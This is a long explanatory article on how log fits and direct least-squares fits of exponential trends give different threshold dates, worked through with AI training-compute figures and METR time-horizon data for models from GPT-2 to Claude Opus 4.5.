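# Fitting exponential trends to AI compute and capability data: how the fitting method changes forecast dates

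## Exponential trends in AI data and how they become dates

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence extend an exponential curve. An analyst collects past values of some quantity, such as the computation that went into each of the largest AI models, and finds the curve of constant percentage growth that comes closest to them. The analyst then extends the curve, and the forecast is the date at which it reaches a chosen level. Two standard procedures, the log fit and the direct fit, measure closeness on different scales, so they can produce different curves from the same data and forecast dates in different years.

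### Exponential growth and the log scale

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every interval of the same length. The formula is

y = A·exp(bt)

where t is time in years, A is the height of the curve at t = 0, b is the growth rate per year, and exp(bt) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power bt. One year later the value is A·exp(b(t + 1)), which is exp(b) times what it was, whatever the starting year. So exp(b) is the yearly growth factor. Nothing here requires growth to be fast: savings at 2% interest grow exponentially. If b is negative the quantity shrinks by a constant factor each year, as some prices do.

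Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

ln y = ln A + bt

which is the equation of a straight line, with slope b and height ln A at t = 0. A chart with a log scale performs the same operation on paper. Equal distances on its vertical axis stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Each tenfold step is one order of magnitude. On such a chart exponential growth looks straight, and a bend means that the growth rate has changed.

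The doubling time is the value of t at which exp(bt) equals 2, which is ln 2 divided by b, or about 0.693/b. Suppose a quantity doubles every 7 months, or 0.583 years. Then b is 0.693/0.583, or about 1.19 per year, and the quantity grows by a factor of exp(1.19), or about 3.3, each year. That is an increase of about 230% a year, not 119%, because the growth compounds within the year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found roughly this pace for the time horizon of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% probability, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

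Published figures come in all of these units. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, gives the growth of training compute for leading language models as 5× per year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 orders of magnitude per year. All three correspond to a b of about 1.61. Converting estimates to b before comparing them is useful because b determines the date. Growth of 5× per year sounds a quarter faster than 4×, but the two values of b, 1.61 and 1.39, differ by only 16%.

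### Least squares and the two fits

Real data points scatter around any smooth curve. The residual of a point is the observed value minus the fitted value, so if the observation is 12 and the curve passes through 10 on that date, the residual is 2. Least squares chooses the A and b that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Squaring stops misses above the curve from cancelling misses below it. It also gives large misses much more weight, since a residual of 2 adds 4 to the total and a residual of 20 adds 400. *How are estimates of the unknown parameters obtained?*, from the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists least squares as one of the two major methods of estimation and describes both as sensitive to outliers.

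A log fit takes the logarithm of every observation and fits a straight line to the results by ordinary least squares. The slope of the line is b, the exponential of its intercept is A, and both come from a short exact formula.

A direct fit keeps the observations in their original units and minimises the sum of squared residuals around the curve y = A·exp(bt). No formula gives b in one step, so software starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly.

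When the points lie almost exactly on an exponential, the two procedures agree closely. Math for College's *Nonlinear Regression*, a textbook chapter, applies both to six readings of radiation from technetium-99m, a tracer used in medical scans. The log fit gives a half-life of 6.0248 hours and the direct fit 6.0232, a gap of about six seconds. The fits differ more in the chapter's second example, where nine values fall quickly at first and slowly later, so that no single exponential passes close to all of them. With the curve fixed at 1 at the start, the log fit gives b = −0.0226, while minimising the squared residuals in the original units gives about −0.031. The first curve halves every 31 units along the horizontal axis and the second every 23, even though the largest value in the data is less than six times the smallest. The difference arises because the log fit gives more weight to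 the small late values, which fall slowly.

### The threshold date

Call the level of interest Y, and let t* be the date at which the fitted curve reaches it. Setting A·exp(bt*) equal to Y, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

t* = (ln Y − ln A)/b

If t = 0 is today, A is the current value of the curve, and the formula divides the distance left to cover on the log scale (the numerator) by the speed, b. It also works for falling quantities, because Y is then below A and the numerator and b are both negative, so t is still positive.

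The table shows how long a curve now at a time horizon of one hour would take to reach a working week, month and year under three doubling times that might be hard to tell apart on a chart of past data. Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours, which makes a working year about 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth rate b | To 40 hours | To 167 hours | To 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
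| 6 months | 1.39 | 2.7 years | 3.7 years | 5.5 years |
| 7 months | 1.19 | 3.1 years | 4.3 years | 6.4 years |
| 8 months | 1.04 | 3.5 years | 4.9 years | 7.3 years |

Going from one hour to a working month takes about 7.4 doublings, so each extra month of doubling time delays the forecast date by 7.4 months. A working year is 11 doublings from one hour, so the same change delays that date by 11 months. If the growth rate b is 10% lower, the wait is 11% longer, which adds a few weeks for a near threshold and most of a year for one that was seven years off.

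An error in A, unlike one in b, moves every threshold date by the same amount. It multiplies the whole curve by a constant factor, and the shift in dates is that factor's logarithm divided by b. For example, in their time-horizon data, Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task models complete 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50% figure, with nearly the same doubling time. With a factor of five and a doubling time of 7 months, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the forecast date by about 16 months, for both a one-day task and a one-year task. Two fits to the same data will usually differ in both A and b, so the gap between their dates combines a constant shift with one that grows with the distance to the threshold.

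Forecasts of training compute can be checked against what has happened since. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in late May 2020, took 3×10^23 operations to train, and put recent growth at 4 to 5× a year. Starting from GPT-3, compute growing 5× a year reaches 10^26 operations in January 2024, and compute growing 4× a year reaches it in August 2024. The first model in Epoch AI's dataset with an estimate above that level was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Choosing 4× instead of 5× moved the date by seven months, but both dates were too early. Part of the reason may be that GPT-3 was the largest model of its time. A projection from a record holder tends to start above the trend, whereas a curve fitted to many models would not.

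### What analysts extrapolate

The series fall into three groups: training compute, capability measures, and costs or prices. The number of orders of magnitude they span varies a good deal. How much a log fit differs from a direct fit depends on this span, because the largest values contribute almost all of the squared residuals in original units.

**Training compute** is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. (FLOP per second instead measures how fast a chip runs.) Training took 3×10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 and an estimated 2×10^25 for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,700 times GPT-3's total. The trend among the top five language models has risen more than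 that since 2020, by a factor of about 10,000 on the Epoch AI dashboard. Over the longer period from 2010 to May 2024, Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5.3× a year for models in the running top ten by compute compounds to about ten orders of magnitude. Analysts mostly extrapolate frontier series like this one, which include only models that rank near the top when they appear, because the threshold date is when the first model reaches the threshold, not when a typical model does.

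**Capability measures** record what models can do. Of these, the time horizon suits an exponential fit best, because it is measured in hours and has no fixed upper limit. METR, the organisation behind the measure, pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent several times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve for the agent's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task can be before the model fails half the time, not how long the model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

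Each point in a time-horizon series is therefore the output of a fit and has its own error. Much of that error is shared across models, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than the horizon of any single model, which means trusting b in the formula more than A. Their series runs from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025), a range of about three and a half orders of magnitude. Later models have extended the range, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which limits the usable range to about four and a half orders of magnitude.

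Benchmark scores, the other common capability measure, are poorly suited to exponential fits. A score that climbs from 5% to 95% of questions correct has grown by little more than one order of magnitude, and it cannot pass 100%. Composite indices avoid this ceiling but need not grow exponentially either. The frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so fitting it requires neither an exponential nor a logarithm.

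**Costs and prices** include both rising and falling trends. The cost of training a leading model grows about 3.5× a year, according to the Epoch AI dashboard, which multiplies it by about 500, or 2.7 orders of magnitude, in five years. The price of computation changes much more slowly. Chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, which cuts the price of a given amount of computing by about a third each year (b = −0.40), or half an order of magnitude in three years. Judging only by the range of values covered, a direct fit can therefore differ from a log fit far more in a compute series that goes back to 2010 than in three years of chip prices.

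### Who uses the dates

Regulators can use forecasts of compute growth to estimate how many models a rule will cover. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, so a regulator who set the threshold at 10^26 would have to supervise many models or raise it. AI developers also need forecasts, because many have committed to tie their safety measures to what their models can do and need to know roughly how long they have to prepare. Kwa and colleagues wrote with that use in mind, and their extrapolation puts a time horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

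## What a log fit and a direct fit each minimise

### The two sums

A log fit chooses a and b to minimise

Σ (ln y − a − bt)²

where the sum runs over all the data points and a stands for ln A. Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives two linear equations, and their solution is

b = Σ (t − t̄)(ln y − m) / Σ (t − t̄)²

a = m − b·t̄

where t̄ is the average date and m is the average of ln y. A point's pull on the slope depends on how far its date lies from t̄. Its size plays no part, so a tiny value from the first year has as much leverage as a huge one from the last.

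A direct fit minimises

Σ (y − A·exp(bt))²

Writing ŷ for the fitted value A·exp(bt), the derivatives are zero when

Σ (y − ŷ)·ŷ = 0 and Σ (y − ŷ)·ŷ·t = 0

Because b is inside the exponential, the equations for the direct fit can't be rearranged to solve for it. Analysts usually search for the solution with the Gauss-Newton method, as Huang and He explain in *Nonlinear Regression Analysis* (2024). The method starts from guesses for A and b, replaces the curve with a linear approximation around them, solves that linear problem exactly, moves the guesses towards its solution, and repeats until the estimates settle. Poor initial guesses can prevent the estimates from settling, so analysts often start with the values from the log fit. If t is the calendar year and b is 1.19, exp(bt) is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, so t should count from a date near the data.

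### How the direct fit weights the points

Let e be the residual on the log scale, ln y − ln ŷ. Then y = ŷ·exp(e), and

y − ŷ = ŷ·(exp(e) − 1) ≈ ŷ·e

because exp(e) is close to 1 + e when e is small. Squaring and adding up gives

Σ (y − ŷ)² ≈ Σ ŷ²·(ln y − ln ŷ)²

A direct fit behaves like a log fit with each point weighted by the square of its fitted value. An observation 10% above the curve adds 100 to the sum of squared errors where the curve is at 100, but only 0.01, a ten-thousandth as much, where the curve is at 1.

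On an exponential curve, the weights also grow exponentially, at twice the growth rate of the data. If the curve doubles from each data point to the next, the weights quadruple, and in a long series the latest point carries three quarters of the total weight and the last two together carry fifteen sixteenths. On a falling series, such as a price, the earliest points are the largest, so they determine the direct fit and the recent points have little effect on it.

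Changing one value in a made-up series shows the size of the effect. The series has eleven yearly values that exactly double each year, from 1 in year 0 to 1,024 in year 10.

| Change to the series | Doubling time, log fit | Doubling time, direct fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Last value raised by half | 11.7 months | 8.5 months |
| Last value cut by a third | 12.3 months | 16.2 months |
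| First value raised by half | 12.3 months | 12.0 months |

With the last value raised, the direct fit passes within 1% of that value but misses most of the others by large percentages. The unaltered series reaches 102,400 (a hundred times its last value) 6.6 years after the data end. With the last value raised, the log fit reaches 102,400 after 6.3 years and the direct fit after 4.3.

The table also shows a limit of the ŷ² approximation, which is symmetrical on a log scale, unlike the direct fit. Raising a value by half and cutting it by a third are changes of equal size on a log scale, but they change the direct fit's growth rate by different amounts. The asymmetry grows with the size of the miss. An observation at twice the curve has a residual of ŷ in the original units, while one at half the curve has a residual of −ŷ/2 and adds only a quarter as much to the sum of squares.

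In a log fit, an observation at 1% of the curve counts as much as one at a hundred times the curve, whereas in a direct fit a positive observation below the curve adds less than ŷ², the square of the fitted value, to the sum being minimised. One faulty measurement near zero can therefore badly distort the slope of a log fit, especially if it falls at either end of the series.

### The noise each fit assumes

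The better weighting for a series depends on how its observations scatter around the trend. The usual standard is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. If residuals follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ everywhere, the probability density of a residual r is proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²). Multiplying the densities of all the points adds up the r² terms in the exponent, so the curve with the smallest sum of squares makes the data most probable. Huang and He prove this for nonlinear curves.

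The argument holds on whichever scale the residuals are normal with constant spread. That gives each fit its own noise model:

- A direct fit is maximum likelihood for y = A·exp(bt) + ε, where ε is normal with the same σ at every date. This is additive noise.
- A log fit is maximum likelihood for ln y = a + bt + ε, again with constant σ, which means y = A·exp(bt)·exp(ε). This is multiplicative noise, and y then has a lognormal distribution around the curve.

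The additive model has odd implications for a series that covers several orders of magnitude. The time horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured run from 2 seconds to 110 minutes. An additive error of ten minutes would be modest at the top of that range, but at the bottom it would be 300 times the value and would often make the observation negative. A multiplicative error of 10% is 11 minutes at the top and a fifth of a second at the bottom.

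A plot of residuals against fitted values helps to distinguish multiplicative noise from additive noise. Under multiplicative noise, the residuals from a log fit form a band of even width, while residuals in the original units spread out as the fitted value rises. Under additive noise, the residuals in the original units form the even band, and the log residuals spread most at small values. If the residuals run below zero, then above, then below again, the fitted curve has the wrong shape, and changing the noise model will not correct it.

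Szabo and Huberman (2008), in *Predicting the popularity of online content*, ran such a check on a large dataset. They used log counts to predict the views of YouTube videos after 30 days from the views after 7 days, and the votes for stories on the link-sharing site Digg after 30 days from the votes after roughly an hour. They sorted the items into 50 groups by early popularity and found that neither the mean nor the variance of the log residuals depended on popularity. The residuals leaned towards high values and two tests rejected normality, but the constant spread supports weighting the points equally. A series of a dozen AI models is much too short for this check, and a fan shape in so few residuals may be chance.

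### Medians, means and the smearing correction

The two fits also estimate different quantities. Under multiplicative lognormal noise, half of the observations fall above exp(a + bt) and half below, so exponentiating a log fit gives the median at each date. A direct fit estimates the mean, though very imprecisely under this kind of noise. The mean is higher than the median because a value at twice the median raises the average more than a value at half the median lowers it. The ratio of mean to median is exp(σ²/2), which is 1.05 when σ is 0.3, 1.13 when σ is 0.5 and 1.65 when σ is 1.

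The lognormal formula depends on the log residuals being normally distributed. Duan (1983) proposed a correction, the smearing estimate, that does not assume a particular distribution. The analyst exponentiates each log residual, averages the results and multiplies the fitted curve by that average. For three residuals of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the exponentials are 0.61, 1 and 1.65, and the smearing factor is 1.09. In an invented example of American medical spending by age on the blog Healthcare Economist, the true average is $6,516. Exponentiating the log fit gives $4,853, about a quarter too low, and smearing gives $6,725, about 3% too high.

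Hydrologists had the same problem when estimating how much sediment rivers carry. According to *Estimating constituent loads* (1989), load estimates can be as much as 50% too low if the bias is left uncorrected, but some of the recommended corrections increase the bias.

A correction of this kind changes A but not b, so it moves every threshold date by the same amount. On a rising series with lognormal noise, it makes the date earlier by σ²/(2b). With a doubling time of 7 months (b = 1.19), the shift is about two weeks when σ is 0.3, five and a half weeks when σ is 0.5, and five months when σ is 1. The shift is larger for slower trends. For a price that falls by a third each year (b = −0.41) with σ at 0.5, the correction makes the date nearly four months later, because the mean lies above the median and takes longer to fall to the threshold.

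Whether to apply the correction depends on the forecast. A projection of total training spending needs the mean, because the total is the mean multiplied by the number of models. A forecast of when a typical new model will cross a threshold can sensibly use the median, because a new model has even odds of exceeding the threshold on the date the median reaches it. Applying the smearing correction there would give an earlier date with no obvious meaning.

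### The case against taking logs by default

The correction above assumes that σ is the same at every date. If σ changes, the mean and median grow at different rates, and a single smearing factor can't correct for this because it doesn't change the slope. Suppose σ falls from 1 to 0.5 over five years, perhaps because later measurements are better. Then σ²/2 falls from 0.5 to 0.125, and the mean grows more slowly than the median by 0.075 a year. If the log fit gives a growth rate of 1.19 for the median, the rate for the mean is about 1.12, so a seven-year wait becomes about seven and a half years.

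Economists know this argument from *The Log of Gravity* (Santos Silva and Tenreyro, 2006), which examined the standard model of how much countries export to each other. In that model, trade rises with the size of the two economies and falls with the distance between them. The model is a product of powers, so researchers had usually taken logs and fitted a straight line. An exponential trend has the same structure, with time in place of the logarithm of economic size.

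To measure how noise affected the estimates, they simulated 10,000 data sets of 1,000 observations each, with a true slope of 1, under four patterns of noise. The table gives the average error in the estimated slope for one of their two variables, with its standard error in brackets.

| Variance of the noise | Log fit | Direct fit |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (additive noise) | 0.39 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.01) |
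| Proportional to the mean | 0.21 (0.03) | 0.00 (0.03) |
| Proportional to the mean squared (multiplicative noise) | 0.00 (0.03) | 0.24 (3.07) |
| A mixture that also depends on the other variable | 0.13 (0.04) | 0.35 (7.52) |

Overestimating a slope of 1 by 0.39 would cut the remaining wait in a forecast by more than a quarter. The log fit overestimates the slope because additive noise is large relative to the small values. Among these values, taking logs stretches observations below the curve downwards more than it stretches those above it upwards, which pulls down the bottom end of the line and makes it steeper. The log fit's standard errors are also small, so an analyst would have no warning that the slope was wrong.

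On real trade data, the choice of fit changed the economic conclusions. In one version of the model, the log fit gave an effect of distance almost twice as large as the estimate from the form of Poisson regression that Santos Silva and Tenreyro preferred. The log fit also implied that a shared colonial history roughly doubles trade, an effect that did not appear in the Poisson regression.

Santos Silva and Tenreyro's paper does not favour direct fits, although opponents of log fits sometimes cite it as if it did. Under multiplicative noise, the direct fit's standard error was about a hundred times that of the log fit, and they judged the direct fit useless in practice for some of the noise patterns they tried. Their objection to log fits also concerns the mean, because they define the trend as the curve that the average observation follows. A changing σ is less of a problem for a forecaster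 who wants the median, provided that the median itself grows exponentially. They also object that zero has no logarithm, which matters for countries that do not trade with each other but hardly matters for AI, where every training run takes some compute.

Biologists have argued about this for longer and more bitterly. They fit power laws, y = a·x^b, to data such as animals' masses and metabolic rates, and taking logs turns these curves into straight lines too. From about 2008, the biologist Gary Packard and others argued that fitting the logged data was flawed and that researchers should fit the curve in the original units. Their argument cast doubt on decades of published exponents.

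In *On the use of log-transformation vs. nonlinear regression*, Xiao, White and colleagues (2011) tested the claim with simulations based on 471 published data sets, running each once with multiplicative noise and once with additive noise. With multiplicative noise, the log fit estimated the exponent better in 91% of cases. With additive noise, the direct fit did better in all but one of the 239 cases that yielded valid simulations. The 95% confidence intervals from the wrong method contained the true exponent as little as 20% of the time.

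They then compared the two noise models on real data. Lognormal noise fitted better in 69% of the data sets and normal noise in 17%, and the rest were undecided. For the metabolic rates of mammals, the log fit gives an exponent of 0.74 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.76), in line with a well-known theory that predicts 0.75. The direct fit gives 0.91 (0.88 to 0.94), which would refute the theory. The data were far more likely under the lognormal model, which favours the log fit and therefore the theory.

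The dispute continued. Packard (2014), in *On the use of log-transformation versus nonlinear regression*, critically re-examined the study. According to a reply by Mascaro (2014), Packard was by then comparing the log fit with two kinds of nonlinear fit, one that assumes constant variance and one that lets the variance change. This comparison is fairer than the original because the shape of the curve and the behaviour of the noise are separate assumptions. An analyst can fit an exponential in the original units while allowing the scatter to grow with the curve.

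One reason to expect multiplicative noise in growth data is that if a quantity grows by a random percentage in each period, every shock multiplies the level already reached. On a log scale the shocks add up, and the sum of many independent shocks is close to normal. Szabo and Huberman give this explanation for the popularity of online content. Measurement errors can also be multiplicative. An estimate of training compute may multiply the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the share of time in use, so a 20% error in any one of them causes a 20% error in the total.

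Multiplicative noise justifies an unweighted log fit only if its relative size is stable over time. Santos Silva and Tenreyro accept that scatter usually grows with the level of a quantity, but not that it must grow in exact proportion. Small counts are noisy in a different way, since the variance of a pure count is about equal to its mean. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) estimates the growth rates of epidemics and allows for Poisson, lognormal or negative binomial noise, because different streams of health data suit different assumptions.

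The log fit is therefore the better starting point for a series spanning several orders of magnitude, but it still needs checking. Ives (2015) argues that transforming the data is adequate for testing whether y depends on x. Estimating a threshold date also requires the size of the slope, so it takes more care.

### Methods in between

The simplest compromise is a weighted log fit, which minimises

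Σ w·(ln y − a − bt)²

with a weight w chosen for each point. If the analyst knows how uncertain each observation is, the natural weight is one over its variance on the log scale, so a model with wide error bars counts for less. Weights can also favour recent data, for instance by halving with each year of age. A direct fit favours the large values of a rising series too, but the growth rate sets the strength of the preference, and nobody has to justify it. With explicit weights a reader can see the choice and try another.

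Poisson and gamma regression with a log link keep the observations in their original units and model the logarithm of the mean as a straight line. (The log link is that last part.) They differ from a direct fit in how they expect the variance to grow. All three methods solve equations of the form

Σ ŷ^k·(y − ŷ)/ŷ = 0 and Σ ŷ^k·t·(y − ŷ)/ŷ = 0

in which (y − ŷ)/ŷ is the miss as a fraction of the fitted value. A direct fit has k = 2, as in the derivation above. Poisson regression has k = 1 and suits a variance proportional to the mean. Gamma regression has k = 0, which gives every point the same weight and suits a variance proportional to the mean squared, as under multiplicative noise. In the eleven-value series with the last value raised by half, the doubling times come out at 8.5 months for the direct fit, 10.2 for Poisson regression and 11.7 for gamma regression, the last matching the log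 fit.

Poisson regression can be used on data that are not counts or even whole numbers. In large samples it estimates the growth of the mean correctly as long as the mean really is exponential, but the usual standard errors are wrong, so the analyst needs robust ones. Santos Silva and Tenreyro recommend it as the default. In their simulations its average error stayed below 0.01 under all four patterns of noise, and gamma regression's stayed below 0.02. But Poisson regression was less precise than the log fit under multiplicative noise, with a standard error of 0.09 compared with 0.03. Gamma regression's was 0.04, but it did worse than Poisson regression when the simulated values were rounded to whole numbers, which introduced errors of 0.11 to 0.17 into the gamma estimates and only about 0.02 into the Poisson ones. *The log of gravity revisited* repeated the comparison, found gamma regression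 the most accurate on simulated data without zeros, and advised choosing the estimator separately for each data set.

It is hard to tell from a small dataset which noise model is right. In simulations by Xiao and colleagues, where the true noise was known, likelihood tests often favoured the wrong model or were inconclusive. They therefore suggest averaging the two sets of estimates, weighted by how well each model fits, when neither has clear support. Averaging gives a forecast date between those from the two fits, which can hide their disagreement unless the analyst reports both dates.

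Robust losses deal with outliers, not with the scale of the noise. The Huber loss squares small residuals but increases only linearly for large ones, so a single distant point cannot dominate the sum. Minimising absolute residuals on the log scale reduces the influence of outliers further, and estimates the median curve without assuming lognormal noise. On the eleven-value series, it gives a doubling time of exactly 12 months whichever end value changes, because the other ten points lie on one line. That is the right answer if the odd point is a mistake, but if it is the newest model in the series and growth has just sped up, the fit ignores the first evidence of the change.

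## The same AI models fitted both ways, with the resulting dates

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-measured 14 AI models on a larger set of tasks, and its dataset is small enough to fit by hand. The calculations below use five of those models to find when an exponential curve reaches 167 hours, or one working month. They illustrate the two methods, but five points are too few for a forecast. METR published none of these fits or dates.

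### Five models and a log fit

The release dates in the table come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Anthropic develops the Claude family of models, and OpenAI developed the other three models in the table. METR's 95% intervals are in brackets, and t is the number of years since the release of GPT-4.

| Model | Release date | t | Time horizon y, minutes | ln y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
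| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | 1.253 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 1.952 | 60 (32 to 106) | 4.094 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 2.092 | 121 (74 to 201) | 4.796 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 2.401 | 214 (117 to 480) | 5.366 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 2.700 | 320 (170 to 729) | 5.768 |

The average of t is 1.829 and the average of ln y is 4.255. Putting these into the formulas for the log fit gives

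b = 7.566/4.515 = 1.676 per year

a = 4.255 − 1.676 × 1.829 = 1.190

so the curve starts at exp(1.190), or 3.29 minutes, and doubles every 151 days. The threshold of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, whose logarithm is 9.212. The curve reaches it at

t* = (9.212 − 1.190)/1.676 = 4.786 years

after GPT-4's release, which is 26 December 2027.

GPT-4 strongly influences this result because its date is so far from the others. It accounts for 74% of the denominator in the slope formula. If its horizon were 4.5 minutes instead of 3.5, which is well within METR's interval, the log fit's date for reaching 167 hours would be 58 days later.

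### The direct fit

The search for the direct fit can start from the log fit's values, A = 3.29 minutes and b = 1.676, which give a sum of squared residuals of 2,028 minutes squared. Raising A to 3.50 minutes without changing b reduces the sum to 1,399. Adjusting both gives the minimum, 1,321, at A = 2.78 minutes and b = 1.767. The doubling time is then 143 days, and the curve reaches 167 hours on about 1 November 2027, eight weeks earlier than the log fit does.

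The sum of squared residuals changes little near its minimum. With b at 1.85 and the best A for that slope, it is 1,383, only 5% higher. On the log scale the ranking reverses, because the log fit minimizes the squared residuals on that scale. They add up to 0.175 for the log fit and 0.212 for the direct fit.

| Model | Observed, minutes | Log fit | Direct fit | Approximate share of weight in the direct fit |
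|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.007% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 87 | 88 | 2.2% |
| o3 | 121 | 110 | 112 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 184 | 193 | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 303 | 328 | 61.5% |

The last column shows the square of each model's observed horizon divided by the sum of the squares. If we square the fitted horizons instead, as in the approximation derived earlier, the share is 4.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share doubles because its observed horizon is about 31% below the curve.

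GPT-4 has almost no effect on either version of the direct fit. Adding a minute to its horizon delays the direct fit's date by about eight hours, compared with 58 days for the log fit.

Both curves miss Claude 3.7 Sonnet by nearly the same amount, and they differ most at the two ends. On the day Claude Opus 4.5 came out, the direct fit was at 328 minutes and the log fit at 303. This difference in level accounts for 17 of the 55 days between the two threshold dates, and the difference in slope accounts for the other 38.

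### Weights between the two

Weighting each point by its size gives a date outside the range of the other two, even though this weighting is between that of the log fit, which weights all points equally, and that of the direct fit, which weights each point by the square of its size.

| Method | Growth rate b | Doubling time | Date for 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log fit | 1.676 | 151 days | 26 December 2027 |
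| Gamma regression | 1.679 | 151 days | 21 December 2027 |
| Log fit weighted by y | 1.809 | 140 days | 13 October 2027 |
| Poisson regression | 1.846 | 137 days | 29 September 2027 |
| Direct fit | 1.767 | 143 days | 1 November 2027 |

This is because growth was uneven. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled every 174 days on average. The doubling time was then 50 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, 137 days from o3 to GPT-5, and 188 days from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5.

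With equal weights, GPT-4 has its full influence, so the slow growth at the start affects the fit. Poisson regression, which weights points in proportion to y, removes most of that influence but keeps enough weight on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 for the steep rise of spring 2025 to count. The direct fit puts nearly nine tenths of its weight on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and growth between those two was slow again. Poisson regression gave an intermediate result on the made-up series in the previous section, where only the last point was out of line, but it need not do so on real data.

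### Adding GPT-2

Longer series go back to GPT-2, which OpenAI released on 14 February 2019. Kwa and colleagues measured its time horizon as 2 seconds on an earlier set of tasks, so the figure is not strictly comparable with the other five. METR did not re-measure any model from before 2023, and its long-run trend also joins the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new ones.

Including GPT-2 lowers the log fit's growth rate from 1.676 to 1.348, which lengthens the doubling time to 188 days and moves the threshold date to about 1 September 2028. The direct fit's date moves by about two seconds. The gap between the two methods' dates widens from eight weeks to ten months.

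GPT-2 barely affects the direct fit because its residual is tiny when measured in minutes. Extended back to February 2019, the direct fit from the previous table gives a horizon of 0.12 seconds. GPT-2's 2 seconds is 16 times as long, but the residual is only 0.03 minutes, and its square adds 0.001 to a sum of 1,321. The five-model log fit gives 0.21 seconds for the same date, and GPT-2's horizon is about nine times as long. On a log scale, the squared residual is 5.0, compared with 0.175 for the other five models combined, so including GPT-2 tilts the line towards it.

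About six of the eight months added to the log fit's date come from the lower slope, and the other two from the curve's level at the end of the data. With GPT-2 included, the log fit gives a horizon of 240 minutes at the release date of Claude Opus 4.5, whose measured horizon is 320 minutes, so the extrapolation starts a quarter below the latest observation. GPT-2 lies above the fitted line, GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lie below it, and the last three models lie above it again, as happens when a straight line is fitted to data that curve upwards on a log scale.

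The growth rate seems to have increased. The horizon doubled every 222 days on average between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and every 151 days between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the growth rate rose by 47%. Epoch AI found an acceleration of 40% in METR's horizons in October 2024, roughly when developers began to release reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. The two percentages are similar, although they split the data at different dates, since GPT-4 came out 19 months before Epoch AI's breakpoint.

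Weights affect the result only when the points don't all lie on one exponential curve. When the growth rate changes, the early and late points follow different curves. The log fit then gives roughly the average growth rate for the whole period, while the direct fit gives the rate among the last few large values. The effect on the date grows with the distance to the threshold, as the table shows.

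| Threshold | Direct fit, with or without GPT-2 | Log fit, five models | Log fit with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (working week) | January 2027 | February 2027 | August 2027 |
| 167 hours (working month) | November 2027 | December 2027 | September 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (working year) | March 2029 | June 2029 | July 2030 |

The 188-day doubling time is close to METR's long-run figures, although those use more models. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* quotes about 188 days from METR's results file, and METR's January announcement gives 196 days.

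An analyst who believes that growth has permanently sped up may prefer the November 2027 date to the September 2028 one, but that is a reason to leave out GPT-2, not to use a direct fit. Fitting the logs of only the five later models makes the same assumption explicit and gives a date only eight weeks later than the direct fit's.

### Other data for the same period

The eight-week gap between the five-model fits is partly luck. METR also published horizons for the same five models on its earlier tasks: 5.4, 56, 94, 138 and 289 minutes. With these values, the horizon in the log fit doubles every 180 days and reaches 167 hours in August 2028. In the direct fit, it doubles every 120 days and reaches 167 hours at the end of July 2027, slightly more than a year earlier.

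On the earlier tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was more than twice GPT-5's, although the two models came out less than four months apart. Claude Opus 4.5 also had 73% of the weight in the direct fit, which made that curve steep. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 11%, which removed most of the jump between them and made the direct fit less steep. They also cut GPT-4's horizon by 35%, which made the log fit steeper, so the two curves came together.

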